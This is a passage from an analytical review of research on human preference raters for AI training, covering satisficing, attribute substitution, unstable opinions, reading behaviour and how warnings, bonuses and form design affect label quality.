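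A rater's mood might also matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under prolonged strain come to prefer responses that give immediate comfort and unconditional validation. In their account, raters treat the feelings a response gives them as evidence of its quality, much as in the affect heuristic. They predict that this preference will grow as raters see more distressing material. So far this is a hypothesis without data on preference raters. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and testing the prediction would require records that only AI companies and their contractors have.

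### Do raters notice what they chose?

Attribute substitution implies that people monitor their own judgments poorly. Wu's experiment provides some evidence about this. Participants justified their choices, four of which had been secretly replaced with the response they had rejected. They missed 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four.

The written justifications suggest that fewer people were inventing reasons than the 91% figure implies. Wu used language models to sort the justifications by which response they described, then checked the results.

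| What the participant wrote | Share of 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| Objected that this was not their choice | 9% |
| Described the response they had actually chosen | 34.5% |
| Described the swapped response | 21% |
| Gave only vague praise | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, participants seem to have explained their real choice from memory while the wrong response was on the screen. They may hardly have looked at the page. Only about a fifth of the justifications clearly defended a choice the participant had not made. Vague justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", could have come from people who were satisficing throughout.

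Weak preferences could also produce missed swaps. The participants' choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for random choices, so the two responses in many pairs may have seemed about equally good to them. Someone who barely prefers one short answer to another has little reason to remember which one they picked, and can find something to praise in either. The page also showed only one response, without an A or B label, so participants could detect a swap only by remembering the text.

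The experiment therefore shows that raters often fail to notice a change in the outcome of their choice, whereas substitution requires that they fail to notice which attribute they judged. A rater could remember every choice perfectly and still have mistaken tone for accuracy. De Neys's comparison of confidence on the bat-and-ball puzzle would apply more directly. Researchers could ask raters how sure they are that they chose the more accurate response, both on pairs where tone and accuracy conflict and on pairs where they agree. Raters who sense the conflict should be less sure when they choose a confident but wrong answer, even if they can't say why.

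## Do raters save effort in the ways satisficing predicts?

If raters satisfice, their labels should get worse when they are tired or less able, and when the task is harder. They should also favor whichever acceptable response they read first. Researchers have tested most of these predictions on other kinds of annotation, such as labeling tweets, and only a few on people comparing AI responses. Results from tweets may not carry over, because a tweet takes seconds to read and raters can save little effort by taking shortcuts.

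### Time on task

Jacob Beck and colleagues (2024) had people label whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. People flagged tweets less often the more they had already labeled. Beck describes the effect as small in *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025).

Satisficing could explain why people flagged fewer tweets over time, since tired people might leave tweets unflagged to avoid thinking about them. But it could also have explained an increase, since tired survey respondents tend to say yes. People may also get used to offensive language, or an extreme tweet may make the next ones look mild. Eckman and colleagues point out that the study's design could not test what caused the decline. It is also unclear whether the later labels were worse, because people may have flagged too much at the start.

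Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, found a much larger change. Three students who were native speakers of Setswana labeled the sentiment of 3,565 Setswana tweets. After a short training round, they worked through seven batches of about 500 tweets over roughly two months. The researchers measured agreement with a kappa statistic, which is 1 when people always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than people picking labels at random. Kappa fell from .92 in the first batch to .60 in the last. With five possible labels, that means two students gave the same label to about 94% of tweets in the first batch and 68% in the last.

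The students' runs of identical labels also grew longer, from an average of about 1.4–1.5 labels in training to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clearest for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of "autopilot" labeling.

Runs also occur by chance, though. The final dataset has 520 positive, 1,445 negative and 1,489 neutral tweets, or 15%, 42% and 43%. If the tweets came in random order and the students labeled each one on its merits, the chance that the next label matched the last would be the sum of the squared shares, about .38. A run would therefore end 62% of the time, and its average length would be

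$$\frac{1}{1-(0.15^2+0.42^2+0.43^2)} \approx 1.6.$$

The late runs are only slightly longer than this, and the early ones are shorter. A change in the mix of tweets could produce the whole increase. A batch with equal numbers of the three labels would have runs of 1.5 on average, and one with 5% positive, 40% negative and 55% neutral tweets would have runs of about 1.9. The longer runs are therefore weak evidence of autopilot, but they don't rule it out, because tired students who chose "neutral" whenever they were unsure would change the mix of labels in the same way.

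A better check would be to shuffle each student's labels within a batch many times and see whether the real runs are longer than the shuffled ones. Longer runs still wouldn't necessarily mean that a student had stopped thinking. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in three datasets that one label can make the same label more or less likely on the next item.

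The labeling times give satisficing little support here. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 by the sixth batch, but the students were about as fast on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about. They sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply, from .82 to .64, in the fifth batch, after their speed had leveled off. Some of the gain in speed probably came from practice.

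The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students had labeled the same tweet.

| Time between the first and last student's label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | .98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | .80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | .80 |
| Over a day | 2,148 | .65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that students working at the same time had similar energy and interpreted borderline cases alike. But agreement of .98 is remarkably high for a task in which the line between negative and neutral is often unclear. To label 901 tweets within a minute of one another, three people must go through the list almost in step. The students could not see one another's labels, but they may have been in the same room, talking about the tweets. If they were, the early agreement was partly a result of working together, and it declined partly because they stopped.

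The time between students' labels may not fully explain the low agreement in the fifth and last batch, since it was below the average for tweets labeled more than a day apart. Students took over 20 days on average to finish labeling the same tweet in that batch, and longer gaps may reduce agreement further. The batch also coincided with tests and assignment deadlines, when busy students would have had less motivation to label carefully. The study cannot separate these causes, and because it followed people over weeks, it provides little evidence about fatigue within one sitting.

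No one has yet tested whether people comparing AI responses get more careless as a session goes on. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded how 300 people read pairs of responses, but each person judged only ten pairs. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, had 32 trained raters each make 100 judgments of helpfulness, harmlessness or both, in random order, while software recorded their actions. They used the data to see how well AI models could imitate individual raters, but these longer records could also show whether the 90th judgment was less careful than the tenth, particularly if some of the pairs appeared twice.

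### Ability

The most detailed evidence on ability comes from people who wrote questions instead of rating responses. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) paid 73 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to write hard multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages, and collected 1,225.

Writing leaves more evidence of effort than choosing between two responses does. The researchers recorded how long people took and what they typed. They also checked for signs of low effort, which were short questions, wording copied from the passage, answers taken from the passage's first or last sentence, and correct answers typed as the first option. Typing the correct answer first takes less effort because the writer already has it in mind.

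They then gave the writers versions of the cognitive reflection test, which measures how often people catch a tempting wrong answer. Frederick's original test has three questions, including the bat-and-ball puzzle. Because it partly measures skill with numbers, the researchers used a verbal version as well as a longer numerical one. Among the 49 writers who took the tests, those with lower scores showed more signs of low effort. The correlations were moderate, and strongest when the researchers combined the signs into one measure.

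With 49 people, even a correlation of .3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from nearly zero to above .5. Low motivation could also explain the correlation, since someone who rushes through paid writing tasks may rush through a test on the same website. The test consists of puzzles in which people accept the first answer that comes to mind, so attribute substitution, like satisficing, predicts the correlation.

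The writers' habits affected the data. The researchers trained an AI model on questions from the third of writers with the most signs of low effort, then tested it on the other writers' questions. It got 83.4% right, compared with 86.9% after training on the same number of questions from randomly chosen writers. However, the signs most directly tied to satisficing, little time and little text, were only weakly related to whether a crude model could answer a writer's questions without using all the information. Copying and similar habits were better predictors. These results can't be applied directly to preference labels, because raters have no shortcut equivalent to copying a sentence from the passage.

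The closest data on preference comparisons come from MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of responses. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs, even though their labels produced the same ranking of the six AI models that wrote the responses.

If ability reduces satisficing, some of this disagreement should come from crowdworkers missing errors that experts caught. But experts may also value different things, such as precision over readability, so their choices can't be treated as the correct answers. Researchers could test the prediction by having outside specialists fact-check a sample of pairs, then seeing whether crowdworkers do worse than experts mainly where the error takes work to find. The errors would have to be ones anyone could find by looking something up, because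 crowdworkers could otherwise miss them for lack of knowledge.

### Difficulty

Malaviya and colleagues also expected people to take more shortcuts on difficult passages. They treated longer passages, and passages with fewer names of people and places, as harder to write about. Neither passage length nor the number of names was meaningfully related to signs of low effort, with correlations between −.09 and .16. Signs of low effort also did not increase with the number of questions a person had written, but people wrote only about 17 on average, which may be too few to tire anyone.

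Abdulmumin and colleagues likewise found that annotators agreed almost as much on the longest tweets (.73) as on the shortest (.77). Annotators also agreed exactly as much on tweets that software had mistaken for another language as on the rest.

These results count against the theory only if the measures capture difficulty, and they probably capture little of it. A longer passage gives a question writer more material. The Setswana tweets were hard to label because of what they meant, and a short ironic tweet can be harder than a long literal one. The instructions told students to label a factual statement about a bad event "neutral" and an explicit judgment "negative", but people often criticize politicians indirectly or ironically. Students confused "neutral" and "negative" 1,448 times, more than three times as often as any other pair.

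There is better evidence that people avoid answers that create more work. Beck found that people corrected fewer errors in suggested labels when they had to supply the right value for each error they flagged.

A few studies have varied or reported the difficulty of comparisons. In *Direct Post-Training Preference Alignment for Multi-Agent Motion Generation Models Using Implicit Feedback* (2025), five people judged 500 pairs of traffic simulations. They took 0.7 seconds on average when a simulation had one road user and 42.1 seconds when it had 80. They spent between half and three-quarters of a second per road user at every level of complexity, so they did not respond to harder comparisons by limiting their time. The researchers recorded only the time, so it is unknown whether the judgments got worse.

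*The urban right to AI* (2026) describes an image-rating project in which 18 participants compared pictures of public spaces on criteria shown next to each pair. Showing all six criteria at once tired people and made the screen harder to use, so the designers showed three at a time. This suggests that raters notice the effort, but not that it changed their choices.

De Langis and colleagues provide the only relevant test with AI responses. People who want to choose well should reread more often when two responses are alike, but the raters reread no more often when the responses were similar in meaning. This could be a sign of limited effort, or it could be sensible, because choosing wrongly between two nearly identical responses matters little. Two responses can also be similar in meaning but easy to tell apart, if one contains an obvious mistake.

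A proper test would compare easy and hard versions of the same judgment. For example, researchers could put the same factual error near the top of a response in the easy version and in the middle of a long paragraph in the hard one. Satisficing predicts that raters will miss the error more often in the hard version, and that the difference will be largest among the least motivated raters.

### Response order

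If preference raters behaved like survey respondents reading a written list, they would favor the response on the left. The prediction is less straightforward for comparisons, because a rater has to read both responses to know which is better, although one who doesn't care can stop after the first.

The raters in the study by de Langis and colleagues showed no such tendency, although the prediction did well in survey research. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs, with the responses randomly assigned to sides, and neither position had a detectable advantage. The reported test result implies a split of roughly 50.5% to 49.5%. With nearly 3,000 judgments, the study would probably have detected an average bias of more than two or three percentage points.

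This finding applies to one unusual interface, however, in which the text was blurred and raters had to move the mouse over it to read it. Some said this helped them concentrate. A rater who would normally glance at the left response and click might pay more attention when they have to move the mouse to reveal each line.

An even split can also occur when some raters always choose left and as many always choose right. Each of the 300 people judged ten pairs, and someone without such a habit would have about a 1 in 500 chance of choosing the same side every time. If several of the 300 did so, they were probably not reading.

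Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, found that a response's position affected how workers read it. They used webcams and mouse movements to follow Mechanical Turk workers who questioned two chatbots side by side. The workers read the left response faster than the right. They looked most at the opening words of the right response, whereas in the left response they looked most at the end of the first line and the start of the next few lines. These differences might influence preferences, but the study does not establish that workers chose one side more often.

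Raters can also avoid deciding by choosing a neutral option. Some of the raters studied by He and colleagues chose "neutral" much more often than others. Among the ten who judged both helpfulness and harmlessness, use of the neutral option on one task correlated .73 with its use on the other. In surveys, by contrast, people's tendency to agree with everything varied a good deal from one set of questions to the next. A stable habit could reflect a rater's general willingness to make an effort, or a personal standard for how large a difference has to be before it counts, which is not a shortcut. Ten people are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

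### How much of the responses do raters read?

Survey researchers have mostly inferred effort from the answers. Studies that track reading measure it more directly and show that many raters leave part of the material unread.

Raters in the study by de Langis and colleagues rarely skipped words at the start of a response but skipped more and more toward the end. On average, they skipped about 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. Eckman and colleagues describe similar behavior in surveys, where eye-tracking shows that people do not read every option in a list.

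Chang and colleagues also found that workers paid the most attention to early text, and that some barely read the responses. The share of such workers was probably higher before the researchers removed 24 of the 83 workers from the data, partly for writing weak summaries of their conversations. Those 24 had done only 9.4% of the tasks. A worker who barely reads the responses and then states a preference comes close to Krosnick's strong satisficer.

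Reading less is sensible when a response is clearly bad from its first line. De Langis and colleagues found that raters who agreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as raters who disagreed (58% and 57%), and they conclude that skimming does not necessarily harm quality. But agreement is a poor measure of quality here, because two raters who both stop halfway will agree about a response that starts well and both miss a false claim in its last paragraph. Skimming could also lead to attribute substitution, if raters sincerely judge the whole response by their impression of its opening.

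*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) cites a long line of psychological research in which people choose faster when they have a strong preference, so fast judgments are not necessarily careless either. The reading data fit this. Raters who disagreed with each other had read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 milliseconds per word compared with 315) and had more often gone back and forth between the two responses. They seem to have spent more time on close comparisons, the opposite of what we would expect from widespread satisficing.

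In the same dataset, some raters may answer quickly because they are rushing and others because the answer is obvious. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to use response times in MultiPref to identify strong preferences, comparing each rater only with themselves, and found that the times did not help. They suspect that the extra questions raters answered about each pair obscured any pattern. Comparing the time each rater spends on obvious and close pairs of similar length would be more informative. A careful rater should slow down on the close pairs, while a rater who clicks without reading should take about the same time on both. Few developers could run this comparison on existing data because standard preference datasets do not record response times (*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2026).

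## When is an unstable label not a shortcut at all?

A shortcut takes the place of a judgment the rater could have made. Both theories therefore assume that more care, or a timely reminder, would have led the rater to a better answer. Sometimes there may be no better answer, because the rater has no opinion, forms one only in response to how the question is asked, or has a firm opinion about something the designers didn't mean to ask.

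### No opinion, a new opinion, or a different question

In the late 1950s, researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times, usually about two years apart. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, reported that only about 13 people in 20 took the same side twice on a typical question. By chance, 10 in 20 would have done so. Answers were least stable on the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing, an issue he thought most people had never considered before the interview. He called such answers "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*.

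If everyone either had a fixed opinion or flipped a coin, a match rate of 13 in 20 would mean that 30% had a fixed opinion and 70% were guessing (0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65). But the same rate would result if everyone leaned weakly towards one side and chose it about 77% of the time (0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65). Two answers per person aren't enough to tell which is true. Gradual changes of mind are a less likely explanation, because answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart.

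Constructed preferences are real at the moment of asking, but people put them together from whatever the question brings to mind. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino in which gamblers chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one.

| | Chance of winning | Win | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12 | 12 chips | 24 chips |
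| Riskier bet | 2 in 12 | 79 chips | 5 chips |

Both bets gain 9 chips on average, so a gambler could reasonably prefer either, and people chose them about equally often. Yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet set a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that people choose mainly by the chance of winning, but set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting it too little.

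Low effort is unlikely to be the main cause. Economists who doubted the result raised the stakes and still found reversals, which disappeared only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Attribute substitution is harder to rule out, since a person who prices a bet by its top prize is relying on the attribute that comes most easily to mind. Unlike with a typical shortcut, though, neither bet was the right answer. Similarly, a rater might give a warm response the higher score when scoring responses one at a time but choose a more precise one when the two are side by side, and there is no better reason to treat one answer as the rater's true preference than the other.

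The third possibility is that raters disagree with one another while each stays consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this can happen when raters understand "helpful" differently and each consistently applies their own meaning. Suppose three such raters rank the same three responses, one as A, B, C, another as B, C, A, and the third as C, A, B. Each would give the same labels if asked again. But two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce those majorities, and a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on these labels would score all three responses the same.

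### Ratings of near-identical items

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such problems in two public datasets. In the first, from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people chatted with 21 language models, often about controversial subjects. They scored responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number from 1 to 100 that they couldn't see. They had no guidelines on what made a response good. In the second, from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people used their own values to rate how harmful 150 requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100.

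Ghafouri and colleagues used software that compares meanings to find pairs of similar items scored by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if its two scores were at least 15 points apart, which is roughly one standard deviation of the differences within a rater. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt, the response and the model were all identical. The researchers sorted these cases by what they thought had caused the labels to differ.

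| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the user's words | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | Agreement that no good person leads an insurrection | 63 and 85 |

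These percentages describe cases selected for being inconsistent, so they don't mean that 57% of labels are non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether unstable raters change the overall verdict. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by theme and measured how widely each person's scores varied within a theme, compared with random groups of that person's scores. The half of raters who varied less gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. The researchers report that filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority's harm label for 18.6% of requests. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency, so a developer could not screen for it in advance.

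### Were the PRISM scores given on different occasions?

Some of the 44 cases meant to show people scoring the same text at different times may instead be identical responses scored side by side. In the first turn of a PRISM conversation, up to four models answered and the participant scored their responses together. The highest-scoring model then wrote both responses in every later turn, as *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study using the data, also describes. Later turns therefore produced about 19,000 side-by-side pairs, each from a single model, and a model will sometimes write the same short text twice.

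Some of the published examples look like such pairs. One person gave scores of 100 and 50 to two identical replies to "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice." The model could easily have written the same reply twice on one screen. The person is less likely to have typed that exact sentence in two conversations and got the same reply from the same model.

A score of 50 may not be a judgment. Kirk and colleagues found a spike at exactly 50 and attributed it to participants not moving the slider. Four of the nine PRISM examples that Ghafouri and colleagues publish, including the greeting, contain a score of 50. Someone who saw two identical replies could have scored one and not moved the slider for the other.

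The greeting's three scores must come from at least two turns, because no turn showed more than two responses from the same model. The participant may have seen different alternatives each time. If the participant used the slider to compare responses, a plain greeting could score 100 beside three clumsy ones and 10 beside a warmer one. The score would then change even though the preference was stable. Researchers could check both explanations by looking up the conversation and turn for each of the 44 cases.

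The larger PRISM figure is also uncertain. A robustness check with the same similarity threshold found 24,138 inconsistent pairs out of 43,933, or 54.9% instead of 19.9%. There is no clear explanation for the difference. If the check matched pairs by prompt alone, it would include different responses to the same prompt, which people ought to score differently. Even among the original 136 inconsistent pairs, only 65 had identical responses.

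### Sorting by content

The researchers could not observe whether a rater had an opinion, so they judged whether anyone plausibly could. They classified as non-attitudes all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges, 7 of the 8 involving factual questions, and none of the 18 about opinions, values or creative tasks.

This strong pattern mostly follows from the sorting rule. If a coder assumes that nobody can have a real preference about a greeting, the coder will classify every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting was interpretive, but they still treat the pattern as evidence that the categories are meaningful.

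The rule is also doubtful for factual questions. One person scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache twice, giving it 89 and 15. The researchers classified this as a non-attitude because nothing about the answer's quality explained the gap. But a careful rater can judge whether a factual answer is accurate, so the 15 could just as well be a careless score.

### What the harm ratings show

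The PluriHarms figure of 35.7% comes from only seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers considered just three of the pairs equivalent. In each of the other four, they thought one request was more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail. In 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater scored the more harmful request more than 15 points higher, which the study's detailed analysis counts as correct.

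The three equivalent pairs are better evidence. Scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to raise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a constructed preference, but it could also be attribute substitution, if the rater judged how alarming the words sounded instead of how dangerous the request was. Some of the difference may also be ordinary wavering. Nobody rated the same PluriHarms request twice, so we don't know how much scores change when the wording stays the same.

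A more basic problem is that the measure used to identify inconsistent raters can flag people for noticing real differences between requests. Li and colleagues started from existing prompts and had a language model write 11 versions of each, from harmless to clearly harmful, then selected 150 requests with an emphasis on borderline cases. Requests on the same theme can therefore differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who notices the differences will give widely varying scores within a theme and look inconsistent, while one who takes the shortcut of going only by the topic, and gives every request about children a 90, will look very consistent.

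The scale's upper limit may also produce part of the link between consistency and strictness. Suppose a lenient rater scores five requests 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. A stricter rater would add 40 points to each but can't go above 100, so the scores become 60, 80, 100, 100 and 100. The variance falls from 800 to 256, although the stricter rater is no more consistent. Comparing each rater's variation with their own usual level corrects for some of this, but not fully if their scores bunch near 100 on dangerous themes and spread out elsewhere.

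The 18.6% is hard to reproduce from the study's detailed results. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether each request scored above 50. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half of the raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published figure may combine the two, since 28 of 150 is about 18.7%. Removing a random half of the raters would probably also change some verdicts, because so many requests were borderline, but the researchers don't report that comparison.

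The finding about traits has the same weakness. Satisficing predicts more inconsistency among less educated raters, but education had no detectable effect. If the measure partly rewards judging by topic, however, this is weak evidence about who was careless. In the study's statistical model, themes accounted for about half of the remaining variation in inconsistency and individual raters for only about 11%. That would make sense if some themes contained a wider range of requests.

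### Could it be inattention?

Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items. They add that inconsistency depends on the wording and the type of content, which carelessness alone would not explain.

The first point would be useful evidence, but they show no analysis to support it. Even if they did, a person can read carefully enough to pass a check and still see no reason to think about a reply to "Hello". The second point relies partly on the sorting by content, which was done by assuming the answer. Carelessness can also depend on content, because people may pay less attention when an item seems trivial. At least one of the 44 cases looks like inattention, since somebody scored a response 91 when it only repeated the user's words.

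The study therefore gives good reason to suspect that some labels reflect no settled opinion, but not a reliable estimate of how many.

### Telling these cases apart from shortcuts

Researchers could get better evidence by showing raters the same item again, rewording it without changing its meaning, swapping the order of the two responses, and asking raters in interviews how they understood the question.

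| | Same item again | Reworded item | Responses swapped | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Label often changes | Changes about as often | Changes about as often | Rater has no view to explain |
| Constructed preference | Usually the same in the same setting | Shifts with the wording | May shift | Rater mentions what the wording brought to mind |
| Different reading | Same | Same, unless the new wording settles the meaning | Same | Rater describes another meaning |
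| Attribute substitution | Same | Same if the misleading cue remains | Same | Rater describes the intended meaning |
| Strong satisficing | Often changes, unless the rater picks by position | Same pattern | A rater who picks by position now favors the other response | Rater may not have considered the meaning |

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't remember their answers. They recommend 15 to 20 repeats per rater. With 20 repeats, the consistency estimate for a rater who is truly consistent 80% of the time would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, so the test can identify someone who answers at random but can't rank ordinary raters. The alternatives surrounding a repeated item also have to stay the same, which PRISM did not ensure.

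Repeating an item can't by itself distinguish a non-attitude from strong satisficing, because both can produce random answers. Varying the rater's effort between showings would help, since extra effort should make a satisficer's labels more consistent but not those of a person with no opinion.

Rewording a question is useful only if the researchers also know how often labels change when the wording stays the same. Equivalent wordings are also hard to write. Ghafouri and colleagues offer "harmful" and "dangerous" as an example, but a cruel joke can be harmful without being dangerous, so a rater who answers the two questions differently may be reading carefully.

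Swapping the order of the responses mainly detects raters who choose by position, because each response keeps its tone and accuracy wherever it appears. If labels change after a swap, researchers should check how often they also change when the same comparison is repeated in the original order. Raters with a non-attitude, meaning no stable opinion about which response is better, would change some labels even without a swap.

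Interviews are the most direct of the four ways to find raters who consistently apply a different meaning. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters. Wu's experiment with swapped responses is a reason not to trust people's explanations of particular choices, but what "helpful" means to them is a different and easier question. Researchers can also check each rater's answer against behavior by showing the rater an informative but cold response next to a kind but vague one and asking which is more helpful. If a rater says that "helpful" means informative but keeps choosing the kind response, a different reading of the word doesn't explain the labels, and a shortcut becomes more likely.

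## Do raters take fewer shortcuts when effort is paid for or made easier?

If raters take shortcuts to save effort, satisficing theory implies that making the task easier or motivating them more should improve their answers. But better pay or a simpler form can't supply an opinion that raters don't have or a definition of "helpful".

### Warnings and promises

*Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback* (Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2017) tested warnings for people who answer too fast. In six experiments, software timed respondents on seven questions, such as how many overnight trips they had taken in the past two years. Anyone who took less than 350 milliseconds per word, too little time for most people to read the question, saw a message asking whether they wanted to reconsider.

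Without warnings, between 37% and 85% of respondents answered at least one of the seven questions this fast. Among people who did so at least once, warnings reduced the number of rushed answers by 10–24%. A single warning worked about as well as repeated ones, and hardly anyone quit the survey.

One experiment used simple arithmetic problems, so the researchers could check whether slower answers were also more accurate. Overall they were not. In the group with warnings, 22.6% of respondents got at least six of the seven problems right, compared with 22.0% in the group without.

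In the same experiment, half of the respondents were asked at the start to commit to thinking carefully about each question, and 99% of them agreed. They rushed 2.0 of the seven questions on average, compared with 2.4 for people who only read a thank-you message. The table shows how many respondents got at least six problems right.

| Education | No warning | Warning | No promise | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
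| High school or less | 8.9% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 9.0% |
| Some college | 16.0% | 22.2% | 19.2% | 18.8% |
| College degree | 34.3% | 30.9% | 26.8% | 38.8% |

Conrad and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps when problems are neither too easy nor too hard, which would explain why warnings helped only the middle group. But even if warnings had no effect, the chance of a statistically significant difference in at least one of three groups would be about 14% (1 − 0.95³). The improvement among college graduates who made the promise is much less likely to be due to chance. Promises and warnings together also cut straightlining to 6.2%, compared with about 12% for either alone or neither.

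The threshold of 350 milliseconds per word would not suit preference raters. Anyone who spent less than about six minutes on a thousand-word comparison would get a warning, including raters who sensibly stopped reading a response that was bad from its first line. A warning may also only make raters look at the text for longer, when they need to check a claim elsewhere.

Conrad and colleagues think that warnings work by making people feel monitored. In his dissertation, Beck describes similar evidence from online labeling work, where workers gave false answers for extra money less often when they sensed they might be caught. In another experiment, workers who were told that their labels would help medical research tended to do more and better work than those who were told that the labels would be thrown away.

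The evidence for shorter sessions is less direct. Conrad and colleagues found more rushing when the seven questions came near the 60th position in a survey than near the start. Warnings worked equally well in both places, so they might partly make up for a long session. Without similar data on preference raters, it is unclear how much a shorter session would help them.

### When reporting an error means more work

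In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested both burden and pay in a preregistered experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from each table was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, and experts had already worked out the right answers.

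The experiment varied three things independently, which made eight groups:

- Half of the workers had to type the correct value whenever they called a figure incorrect.
- Half saw three correct figures at the start, and the other half saw three wrong ones.
- Half could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

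Workers who had to type corrections accepted more of the wrong figures, as satisficing predicts, but they also rejected fewer of the right ones, so their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. This difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics and time on the task.

A small change in accuracy can hide larger changes in behavior. Suppose the share of wrong figures that workers accepted rose by $u$ percentage points and the share of right figures they rejected fell by $o$ points. With four wrong figures and three right ones, a gain of 2 points in accuracy means that

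$$\frac{3o - 4u}{7} = 2.$$

If $u$ was 3 points, $o$ must have been almost 9. Some workers may have looked for the right value to type and found that the AI's figure was correct after all. That is a benefit, but a developer who employs people to catch an AI's mistakes may care more about the mistakes those people miss.

The increase in missed errors is less certain than the drop in rejections. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, in Beck's dissertation, having to type a correction lowered the odds of rejecting a figure by about 14% for workers who had no bonus and saw correct figures first. The increase in missed errors among these workers was not statistically significant.

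Survey researchers call this behavior motivated misreporting. Many surveys ask a filter question, such as whether the respondent bought any clothes last month, and follow each "yes" with more questions. In *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys*, Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues (2014) concluded that respondents learn this pattern and start answering "no" to avoid the extra questions. They could check the answers against administrative records. Answers were more accurate when interviewers asked all the filter questions before any follow-ups, which gave respondents no chance to learn the pattern. However, the underreporting did not always occur.

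*Misreporting Among Reluctant Respondents* (Bach et al., 2020) defines motivated misreporting as deliberate, which would make it satisficing rather than unnoticed substitution. The emissions experiment doesn't show whether workers were deliberately avoiding work. Some may have known that a figure was wrong and accepted it, while others may have stopped looking for errors because finding one would mean more typing. The software did not record the order in which workers saw the tables, so the researchers couldn't test whether the avoidance grew as workers got used to the task.

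### Forms that ask for a reason only sometimes

Rating forms can create the same incentive. Suppose a form asks for a written explanation only when a rater reports a factual error or calls one response "much better". Raters who want to finish quickly can avoid writing one by choosing "no error" and "slightly better". These shortcuts all skew the labels in the same direction, so a majority vote won't remove the bias, and a reward model trained on the labels will penalize false claims too little.

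Beck cites evidence that asking for reasons can improve labels, but also that experienced crowdworkers often skip the reasons when they are optional. HelpSteer3-Preference avoided this problem by requiring a reason for every choice, but this adds cost. Beck suggests asking for reasons in a small pilot, where they can reveal confusing instructions.

For tasks in which people correct an AI's work, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge whether each suggestion is right and another group fix the wrong ones. A preference study could instead request reasons for a random sample of comparisons, whatever the rater chose, so that no answer brings more work than another. However, requiring an explanation only when a rater reports an error may discourage false reports, and random requests would remove that benefit.

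### Making comparisons easier

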